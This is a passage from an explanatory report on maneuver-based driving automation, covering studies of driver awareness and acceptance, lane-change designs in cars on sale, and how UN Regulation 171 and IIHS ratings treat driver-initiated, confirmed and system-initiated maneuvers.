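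Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes*, apply the idea of involving drivers in lane changes to conditional automation, where the driver is allowed to stop supervising. A lane change could then get someone who has been reading to look up every few minutes, which is a different benefit from the one the Darmstadt group hoped for. A driver under partial automation should already be looking at the road, so a benefit in one kind of car would not guarantee the same benefit in the other.

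Lane changes suit such experiments because researchers can vary who decides on them separately from who steers. The argument for maneuver commands becomes much stronger if drivers who only decide are as ready to take over as those who also steer. If only the drivers who steer are readier, the benefit comes from having their hands on the wheel, as the 2008 experiment with H-Mode suggested.

### More awareness without better takeovers

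Even a clear improvement in awareness might not lead to better takeovers. Van den Beukel and colleagues compared three interfaces for partial automation in a driving simulator. The first gave only acoustic warnings. The second added system status information and warnings behind the steering wheel. The third used light to direct the driver's attention outside the car and vibrated the seat when the driver needed to intervene.

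With the lights, drivers detected hazards better and had higher situation awareness in some scenarios. But neither the second nor the third interface helped them intervene better than the acoustic warnings alone. Van den Beukel and colleagues suspect that the combination of signals in the third interface annoyed drivers when they had to act. They conclude that supervising and intervening benefit from different interface features.

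This experiment didn't involve maneuver commands, but it is relevant to the last step of the argument from attention, that awareness leads to a successful takeover. Pfromm's steering failure on the straight is a second example. All the drivers said they had noticed the car leaving the road, but some did nothing because they expected it to correct itself.

Simpler methods may also raise awareness. Van den Beukel and colleagues cite a 2014 review by de Winter and others as finding that automation can improve situation awareness over manual driving if drivers are motivated or instructed to use their spare capacity to observe their surroundings. Maneuver commands would have to raise awareness more than such an instruction does to justify the extra controls.

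### What a direct test needs

A fair test would use the same automated car and route for everyone. One group would choose the maneuvers, a second would confirm or reject the car's proposals, and a third would only supervise while the car chose. All three would get the same instructions about monitoring. The route would need enough traffic to make overtaking a real decision, and also quiet stretches with little to choose.

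A study should also include different kinds of failure and report the results for each separately, since choosing maneuvers may help with some and not others. The researchers would need to record whether the car stopped in time or stayed in its lane, since putting a hand on the wheel can count as taking over even if it doesn't change what the car does.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 85 percent of supervising drivers take over after a steering failure, about the same share as in Pfromm's study, and that choosing maneuvers raises this to 95 percent. That would cut missed takeovers by two thirds. Researchers would need about 140 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance. Pfromm's study had 77 in total. Comparing reaction times would require fewer drivers, but it would leave out those who never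 react, who are the most likely to crash.

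## Whether drivers accept the role

Maneuver commands help only if drivers are willing to use them, and even drivers who like giving commands could neglect the rest of the job, which is to supervise the car and take responsibility for it. The Darmstadt researchers looked into both problems. They studied acceptance from the start, and TU Darmstadt lists the driver's understanding of the role among the research questions of the second Conduct-by-Wire project.

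### Three studies of acceptance

In *User acceptance of cooperative maneuver-based driving*, Kauer, Franz and colleagues (2012) summarize three studies, which Franz also describes in his thesis.

| Study | Participants | Average age | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway simulator | 41 (32 men) | 28 | Drove 120 km with maneuver commands and 120 km by hand, then rated the system |
| Two focus groups | 20 (11 men) | 30 and 22 | Discussed when they would use the system |
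| Online survey | 118 (91 men) | 28 | Answered questions about using the system |

In Schreiber's simulator experiment with the touch display, participants found the system easy to use and regarded it as something new. On the System Usability Scale, which runs from 0 to 100, they gave maneuver commands 75.4 and conventional driving 70.1, which was not a significant difference. The score for conventional driving seems low for controls that people have used for years. The simulator's wheel and pedals may have felt worse than a real car's, which would make the commands look better by comparison.

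Participants liked the idea in principle, but some said they would use the system only to a limited extent or not at all. Kauer and colleagues suspected the question had been too vague, because participants didn't know what kind of trip to imagine, so they asked the focus groups when people would want such a car. Participants mentioned routine trips, such as commuting, and trips on which the driver is tired or distracted. Their examples included long business trips, the drive to a holiday destination and the drive home from a party at night.

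The online survey confirmed these preferences. Almost all participants were willing to use Conduct-by-Wire for routine trips, which Kauer and colleagues thought made it interesting for company cars. Some still rejected such a highly automated system altogether.

The vague question probably explains some of the earlier reluctance. But people are also likely to answer more favorably when researchers ask about trips that a focus group has already picked as suitable. The samples were also narrow, since three quarters of the participants were men and most were young.

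A bigger limitation is that the simulator study compared maneuver commands only with manual driving. Participants might have been just as happy, or happier, with a car that chose its own maneuvers. The results show that people would like help with driving, but not that they want to choose the maneuvers themselves.

Kauer and colleagues conclude that acceptance depends on the driver's personal traits as well as on the situation. Research on automated cars in general suggests which traits might matter. People with a strong desire for control tend to be less willing to use automated cars, and people who like technology tend to hand over more of the driving. Maneuver commands might appeal to people who want control but dislike steering in traffic jams, though they would appeal less to people who enjoy steering.

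### Help for tired drivers

Participants seem to have wanted Conduct-by-Wire most for the trips on which they would be worst at supervising it. The driver has to watch the car and take over if it fails, and someone driving home tired from a party is in no state to do that.

Commuting poses a problem because the driver gives the same commands in the same places every morning, and after a few weeks these may require hardly any thought. In *Automated driving*, the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV) point out that people perform demanding tasks best when they are moderately alert. They count supervising a Level 2 motorway system among the monotonous tasks that can lead to poor performance or failure.

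High acceptance is therefore partly a warning sign. People who want the car mainly so they can relax are asking for at least conditional automation, and they may treat a car with maneuver commands as if it offered that.

### Feeling like a driver

Kauer, Franz and colleagues (2014) suspected that using a highly automated car changes how people see themselves, and that this change makes them less willing to accept the car. In *The influence of highly automated driving on the self-perception of drivers*, a combined simulator and field study based on Conduct-by-Wire, they found that acceptance was highest when the system changed drivers' self-perception little.

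Whether drivers accept the role affects responsibility as well as sales. Winner and Hakuli left the choice of maneuver to the driver partly so that the driver would remain responsible. But people who feel like passengers may not act on that responsibility, even if the law requires them to. Taxi passengers don't check the mirrors before a lane change, because they consider that the taxi driver's job.

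The result suggests that designers can make a car that is popular and still lets the driver feel in charge. It would also favor maneuver commands over pure supervision if people feel like drivers because they choose the maneuvers. That is plausible, but testing it requires a comparison with people who only supervise.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Losing the feeling of being a driver may make people dislike the system, or people who dislike it for other reasons, such as its braking, may be quicker to say that it has turned them into passengers. In the second case, changing the controls to preserve their feeling of being drivers wouldn't make them like the system any better.

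Even drivers who still feel like drivers may not monitor the system. Most of Pfromm's participants listed giving commands among their tasks, but few listed monitoring. A driver could feel fully in charge because they give commands, yet still miss a fault. Feeling like a passenger is therefore a warning sign, but the absence of that feeling is little evidence that a driver is monitoring the system.

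Drivers can continue to like a system while paying less attention to the road. In Franz's four-week study, participants rated how stimulating and appealing they found pieDrive at 5.1 out of 7 after their first drive and 4.9 after their last. They gave the wheel and pedals about 4 both times. Over the same period, some of them began to spend more time looking around instead of at the road, a change that a manufacturer tracking only customer satisfaction would have missed.

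### Acceptance after failures

Pfromm concludes that experiencing staged failures of the PRORETA 3 car did not greatly reduce drivers' acceptance. Average acceptance was 5.22 on a seven-point scale before the failures and 4.78 afterwards. Drivers also considered the failures controllable.

That description is fair, but the drop looks larger relative to the scale's neutral point. If that point is 4, the average lost more than a third of its distance above neutral. The rating still stayed positive, even though the car had just failed to brake for a red light or to steer into a bend.

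Drivers may have been so forgiving because they knew that the car was a prototype and drove it on an empty airfield with an experimenter on board. People who had paid for the car and had their children in the back would probably judge it more harshly. Some drivers also had less to forgive, because two thirds of those who experienced the speed limit failure did not recognize it.

It isn't clear that a small drop in acceptance is desirable. If acceptance collapsed after a single fault, people would switch the system off and lose whatever benefits it has. But ideally, drivers who have seen the car fail would keep using it and watch it more closely. Pfromm's participants kept their good opinion of the car, but experiencing failures did not make them noticeably better at recognizing later ones.

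The drivers' belief that the failures were controllable is not reassuring, because some of these drivers had done nothing to control them. Drivers who believe they could have handled a fault have little reason to supervise more carefully next time.

### Whether people want a say

The Darmstadt participants judged maneuver commands when few people had ridden in a car that steered itself. Automated cars have since become much more capable, which could make people less interested in choosing maneuvers, depending on why they wanted to choose them.

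Some people want control because they don't trust the car. *eHMI*, a 2021 review of how automated vehicles communicate with people outside them, cites a survey of more than 600 American drivers in which acceptance fell as the degree of automation rose. Many would accept partial automation, but only 15.5 percent would be satisfied with a fully automated car. The survey is old, and most respondents had probably had little experience with fully automated cars. The review also notes that acceptance tends to grow as the technology develops and spreads, so a wish for control that comes from distrust should fade.

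Robotaxi passengers already pay for rides in which they choose only the destination. This shows that many people can do without choosing maneuvers, at least when they aren't responsible for the driving.

Other reasons for wanting control would remain even if the car drove perfectly. Detjen and colleagues imagine a passenger who wants to overtake a truck because it blocks the scenery. People also sometimes ask a competent taxi driver to slow down. Such wishes are probably occasional, so they justify offering a few commands but hardly a system in which the person chooses every maneuver.

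Several experiments suggest that people like to keep some part in driving. Baltzer's participants enjoyed having more to do in Loose Rein than in Secured Rein. In the lane-change study by Madigan et al., drivers preferred ordering an overtaking maneuver with a lever to taking back control and steering themselves. That result fits maneuver-based driving well, although the drivers could not let the car decide when to overtake.

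*Adaptive automation* (2018) describes a simulator experiment on whether the driver or the automation should be the backup. In the "Backup" condition, people steered by hand and the automation took over while they looked away from the road. In the "Forced" condition, the automation steered but handed control back whenever they looked away. Of the 31 participants, 22 liked the Backup drive most, eight preferred ordinary manual driving, and one preferred Forced.

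Almost anyone would dislike the Forced condition, because it returned the steering at an especially bad moment. Its unpopularity therefore doesn't show that people want automation to support them rather than having to support the automation. The eight people who preferred to steer without any help are more relevant, because they resemble the drivers who rejected Conduct-by-Wire outright. Three participants also commented that they would rather switch control themselves, so even welcome help can bother people if they can't decide when it starts.

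### Feeling in control without deciding

Drivers may feel in control without having much actual control. Psychologists call the feeling of causing what happens the "sense of agency". In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (2021), 19 people drove in a simulator with and without a system that helped them slow down, and rated their sense of agency after each of 40 trials. The ratings were nearly the same with and without the system, whether the risk was high or low.

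This result is encouraging for designers who worry that any automation makes people feel like passengers. But the system only helped with slowing down, whereas Conduct-by-Wire takes over the steering and both pedals, so the result can't show how much further automation can go before people stop feeling like drivers.

Telling people what the car is currently doing may also help. Detjen and colleagues suggest that it can give them a feeling of control, and they cite research in which such openness increased trust. They propose, for example, a list of the car's upcoming maneuvers.

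If a list is enough to make people comfortable, comfort is a weak argument for letting them choose, because a manufacturer could show passengers that the car is about to overtake and leave the decision to the software. Greater comfort and trust also aren't always better for a driver who must supervise. Many of the drivers who failed to react in Pfromm's experiment said they had trusted the system. They needed a more accurate idea of what the car could do, and feeling more in control might have made them even less likely to intervene.

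### When a choice becomes a chore

Drivers can also find it tiresome to be involved. In the Honda experiment, some felt obliged to keep giving the car hints. Franz's participants did less of the driving with pieDrive than with a wheel and pedals, but on their last drive they still found it more distracting, rating the distraction at 3.0 out of 7 compared with 2.1.

These studies are small and cover very different systems, so any pattern is tentative. People seem to like being able to intervene but dislike having to. Asking the car to overtake gives a passenger something they want, while having to confirm a fifth speed limit in ten minutes is work the driver does for the system.

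Most people would probably prefer every command to be optional, so that the car chooses its own maneuvers unless the driver wants something else. But this solution undermines the argument from attention, which relies on drivers having to make decisions regularly. Drivers who don't have to choose will probably choose least when they are tired or bored, which is when they most need a reason to look at the road.

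## Maneuver commands in cars on sale and in regulation

A small part of maneuver-based driving has been on sale since the mid-2010s, when Tesla and Mercedes-Benz introduced lane changes that the driver requests with the indicator stalk. While the car is steering and holding its speed, the driver moves the stalk, and the car checks the neighboring lane and moves over. This is Conduct-by-Wire's "change lane left" command, given with a control that every driver already knows.

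Carmakers did not adopt the other maneuvers in the catalog in the same way. Cars that can turn at junctions were built to follow the navigation route instead of waiting for a command. Some models now change lanes this way too.

### Requests, proposals and decisions

In most systems on sale in 2023, according to CNN (2023), the driver used the turn signal either to request a lane change or to agree to one the car suggested. BMW's Highway Assistant, which came out with the 5 Series that year, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h and confirm a suggested lane change by glancing at the wing mirror. According to BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic*, the newer iX3 also suggests lane changes for junctions and exits when route guidance is on.

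The glance is a clever control because it doubles as a check the driver should make anyway. Few participants in the Ulm overtaking experiment looked in the rear mirror before approving, whereas a BMW driver who confirms by gaze has at least turned towards a mirror. But drivers also look in the mirror to decide whether to approve, so the glance that reveals a fast car coming up behind may already have counted as approval. The BMW's sensors then have to prevent the maneuver. Confirming with a stalk avoids this problem but lets the driver approve without looking.

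Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, introduced in 2018, suggested lane changes on motorways and waited for the driver to confirm them by moving the stalk. In 2019, Tesla let owners switch the confirmation off. In its later Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the car chooses lane changes and turns by itself, although the driver can still ask for a lane change. Similarly, General Motors' Super Cruise at first changed lanes only when the driver used the indicator, and later also did so on its own.

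Mercedes followed in November 2026, when it won German approval for MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, which drives along a navigation route and handles lane changes, merging and turns at junctions. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) reports that selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich get it from December and that a wider German launch should follow in the first half of 2027. The system still counts as partial automation.

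Some cars on sale also accept spoken requests. In 2025, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto introduced a driving system that responds to requests such as turning left ahead or going faster. The car otherwise selects maneuvers itself, so drivers use speech to intervene, much as Detjen and colleagues proposed for passengers.

| System | Who chooses a lane change | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla and Mercedes systems of the mid-2010s | Driver | Moves the indicator stalk |
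| BMW Highway Assistant | Car proposes, driver confirms | Glances at the wing mirror |
| GM Super Cruise, current versions | Driver or car | Indicates, or leaves it to the car |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Car, unless the driver asks for one | Supervises, can use the stalk |
| Li Auto's 2025 system | Car, unless the driver asks for one | Supervises, can speak a request |
| Mercedes MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO | Car, following the navigation route | Enters a destination and supervises |

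In the last three systems, the driver chooses a destination and watches the car. Driver input at the guidance level, where Conduct-by-Wire was meant to keep the driver, has become optional.

### The Vienna Convention

Winner and Hakuli had a legal reason for leaving maneuvers to the driver. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times and to perform whatever maneuvers the situation demands. A car that picked its own maneuvers was hard to reconcile with this requirement. In Conduct-by-Wire, the driver orders the maneuvers and can brake or steer at any moment, so the driver arguably still controls the car and remains responsible for it.

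An amendment in force since March 2016 made this argument largely unnecessary. The Convention now allows systems that influence how a vehicle drives if they meet the UN's technical regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off. A supervised car that decides on its own lane changes meets the second condition, as Conduct-by-Wire does, because that condition depends on whether the driver can intervene, regardless of who chose the maneuver. A further amendment, in force since 2022, allows automated driving systems that need no human driver while they are operating, subject to national law.

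The Convention therefore no longer gives designers a reason to prefer maneuver commands. The restrictions that still matter are in the technical regulations.

### Three kinds of maneuver in UN rules

A UN forum in Geneva writes these regulations. The EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries apply them, but the United States does not.

Lane changes first came under UN Regulation 79, which covers steering. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the 2018 amendments added provisions for driver-initiated lane changes. The driver had to request each one with the indicator, and in the 2018 version the car had to start crossing the line three to five seconds later or cancel the maneuver. Schreiber had allowed ten seconds. The regulation also confined such systems to motorways. The newer Regulation 171 removed that limit, according to the transport technology partnership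 ERTICO.

Regulation 79 has categories for systems that propose or decide on lane changes, but it did not set out requirements for approving those systems. BMW therefore needed a special exemption in Germany for its 2023 system.

Regulation 171, which came into force on 22 September 2024, filled the gap. It covers partial automation under the name "driver control assistance systems". UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) defines a maneuver as a change of trajectory that takes the vehicle at least partly out of its lane or its direction of travel. Following the road is therefore not a maneuver, which matches how Schreiber's participants used the word. The definition does cover swinging out around a parked van, for which Conduct-by-Wire had no command.

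| Kind of maneuver | What must happen before the car starts it | Position in Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands it, without a prompt from the car | Covered since September 2024 |
| Driver-confirmed | The car proposes it for a good reason and leaves enough time to answer, and the driver agrees | Covered since September 2024 |
| System-initiated | The car gives the driver enough notice to react, where possible at least 3 seconds | Detailed rules left blank in 2024, added by later amendments |

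In all three cases, the car must not start a maneuver if it detects that the driver is disengaged, for example looking away from the road. It must also have sensors that reach far enough to the front, side and rear.

One confirmation can cover several movements, because the regulation treats maneuvers as one if they follow each other closely and serve a single goal, such as a lane change combined with crossing a junction. A "confirmed" maneuver may therefore include movements that the driver did not decide on separately.

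The driver is responsible for all three kinds of maneuver, whoever gives the command. For maneuvers the car initiates, its maker must have designed it to follow national traffic rules. The car only assists with maneuvers the driver initiates and need not ensure that they are legal. The Conduct-by-Wire design was stricter, since Franz's car discarded any path it was not allowed to use before offering the driver a choice.

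### How much the car has to check

Under Regulation 171, the car must check the traffic itself before every lane change, including those that the driver requests, and may not rely on the driver to have checked.

Suppose an automated car is following a lorry at 80 km/h and another car is approaching in the left lane at 130 km/h. The automated car may cross the line only if the other driver could match its speed by braking at no more than 3 m/s², beginning 0.4 seconds after the crossing starts. The distance between them must never drop below what the automated car covers in one second. The faster car closes at 13.9 meters per second, so it gains about 6 meters before it brakes and 32 meters while braking. The one-second gap adds another 22 meters, so the faster car must be at least 60 meters back. If the sensors have not had the faster car in full view for a second before the crossing starts,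 the rule allows 1.4 seconds before braking instead of 0.4, and the required distance grows to 74 meters.

Lane changes that the car proposes have to meet a stricter standard. The car should aim not to make another driver brake at all, unless the traffic makes it necessary. Even after its own driver has agreed, the car must not change lanes if the reason for the maneuver no longer exists or the lane is no longer free.

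Two other provisions relate to problems from the earlier experiments. If the car suppresses a lane change, it must inform the driver with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Franz's first displays did not show that the car was waiting for a gap. The original regulation also prohibits changing into a lane meant for oncoming traffic, which rules out overtaking on a two-lane rural road, as in the Ulm experiment.

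The regulation also deals with the missed speed limits in Pfromm's study. If the car detects a limit below its current maximum speed, it must lower that maximum automatically and alert the driver by sound or touch, although drivers may turn this alert off permanently. Manufacturers may also let drivers confirm or reject each change, as Pfromm recommended. Neither measure helps if the car misses the sign.

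### Letting the car decide

The first set of amendments to Regulation 171 made it possible for cars to initiate maneuvers and for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). The amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025).

A second set of rules, which the member countries adopted in June 2026, goes further. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a nonprofit that campaigns for safer roads, explains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that cars may initiate maneuvers such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all roads, including in town. Mercedes expects the framework for its new system to take effect in January 2027.

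The amendments met some resistance. China's representative asked whether there was any evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The chair of the responsible task force replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety defects in the previous one. This explains the frequent changes but doesn't answer the question about evidence. Norway also objected that hands-off driving and system-initiated maneuvers might bring these systems too close to automated driving, in which the driver no longer has to supervise.

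The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in 2026 after more than 18 months of assessment. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* argues that strict monitoring of the driver makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objects that the system appears to go beyond the second set of amendments. It seems to differ from them mainly in towns and on rural roads, where the amendments permit system-initiated maneuvers only with hands on the wheel. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* describes the Tesla decision as one about combining such maneuvers with hands-off driving on those roads.

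The approval initially applied only in the Netherlands, but several other EU countries have since begun to recognize it. A vote on admitting the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in the EU, throughout the bloc could take place on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reports that France intends to vote in favor.

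### What the safety ratings ask for

In the United States, the clearest demand for keeping the choice with the driver comes from insurers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which they fund, rates how well partial automation guards against inattention and misuse. According to IIHS, to earn a "good" rating a system must require the driver to initiate or confirm every automated lane change, monitor the driver's gaze and hands, and slow the car to a stop if the driver ignores its warnings.

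In March 2024, IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* rated 14 systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The systems did best in driver involvement, the category that includes the lane-change requirement, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), so that requirement was not the main obstacle. It could become a bigger one as more cars choose their own lane changes, which the UN amendments now permit but the requirement rules out.

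The institute asks so much of these systems because partial automation makes it easier for attention to wander. That is a good reason to keep drivers involved, but it doesn't show that confirming lane changes keeps them involved. The requirement treats a request and a confirmation as equally good, even though a driver has to notice a slow lorry and think of passing it before requesting a lane change, but can wait for the car to suggest one when only confirming.

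IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* describes a survey in which drivers overwhelmingly preferred lane changes that they trigger to ones that the car starts by itself. But a survey can't show how people feel after a year of commuting, when requesting the same lane change for the hundredth time may seem more of a chore.

### What field data can show

IIHS's sister organization has found that features which warn the driver or intervene in an emergency reduce insurance claims. But IIHS reports little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

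These data are too coarse to show who should initiate a lane change. A claim usually records that two cars collided, but not whether the driver or the software initiated the lane change. Comparing crashes per kilometer would also be misleading if one design changes lanes more often. Schreiber's participants changed lanes less often with commands than by hand, and a car that looks for chances to overtake might change lanes more often. A fair comparison would count crashes and near misses per lane change, on similar roads and in similar traffic.

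Manufacturers' own figures don't fill the gap. BMW Group's *200 million kilometres of hands-free driving with the BMW Highway Assistant* (2026) presents that distance as proof of the system's reliability. German motorways have roughly one to two deaths per billion vehicle-kilometers, so 200 million kilometers of ordinary driving would involve less than one death on average. The figure shows that many people use the system. To show that it is safer than driving by hand, or that confirming by a glance helps, BMW would have to publish how often things went wrong and compare that rate with a baseline.

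The new rules may produce better data because they require manufacturers to report serious crashes to the approval authorities and to report regularly on how their systems perform. These reports could help compare the designs if they record who started each maneuver. In Europe, someone would also have to collect them in one place, and ETSC complains that no EU agency does this.

### A check or a reflex

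Another reason to require confirmation, besides attention, is that it changes what happens when the driver does nothing. If the driver has dozed off or is reading a message, a car that needs confirmation stays in its lane. Without that requirement, the driver's silence counts as consent, and the car changes lanes unless somebody stops it.

Cameras can do part of this job. Regulation 171 already forbids the car to start a maneuver while it detects that the driver is looking away, so a driver who is visibly reading should get no lane changes under either design. But under the original version, a driver who has looked away can count as attentive again after looking back for a fifth of a second, if the manufacturer considers that long enough for the situation. A driver could therefore miss most of a three-second notice and look up just before the car starts the maneuver. The second set of amendments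 strengthens the monitoring, but cameras still detect only where the eyes are pointing. According to the regulation, current monitoring can't directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere, which is ETSC's main objection to relying on gaze.

Confirmation could help when a driver is staring at the road but thinking about work. It helps only if the driver doesn't answer, or becomes alert enough to check before answering. If the driver says yes out of habit, the car moves over just as it would have without asking.

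Drivers seem likely to confirm the car's proposals out of habit when those proposals are nearly always right. If a commuter confirms 20 lane changes a day and one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, the commuter will meet a dangerous one about every 500 working days, or once in two years. Until then, checking the mirror never changes the outcome. In the Ulm experiment, most participants approved too early after only a dozen harmless maneuvers.

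The driver's check is also redundant whenever the car's sensors have already detected the danger, so it can only prevent crashes that the car would have missed. Such cases exist. If the sensors detect nothing behind, Regulation 171 lets the car assume that any approaching vehicle just beyond their range is doing at most 130 km/h, but parts of the German motorway network have no speed limit. Suppose the automated car is behind the lorry at 80 km/h, its sensors reach 100 meters back, and a car just beyond that is doing 200 km/h. The 60 meters in the earlier example are clear, so the automated car may pull out. To keep the same one-second gap, the other driver would have to brake at more than 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

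A driver can see that car in the mirror, since people can see much further than 100 meters. Judging its speed is harder, because a car that far away hardly seems to grow during a short glance. A driver who has learned that a glance counts as confirmation has little reason to look for longer.
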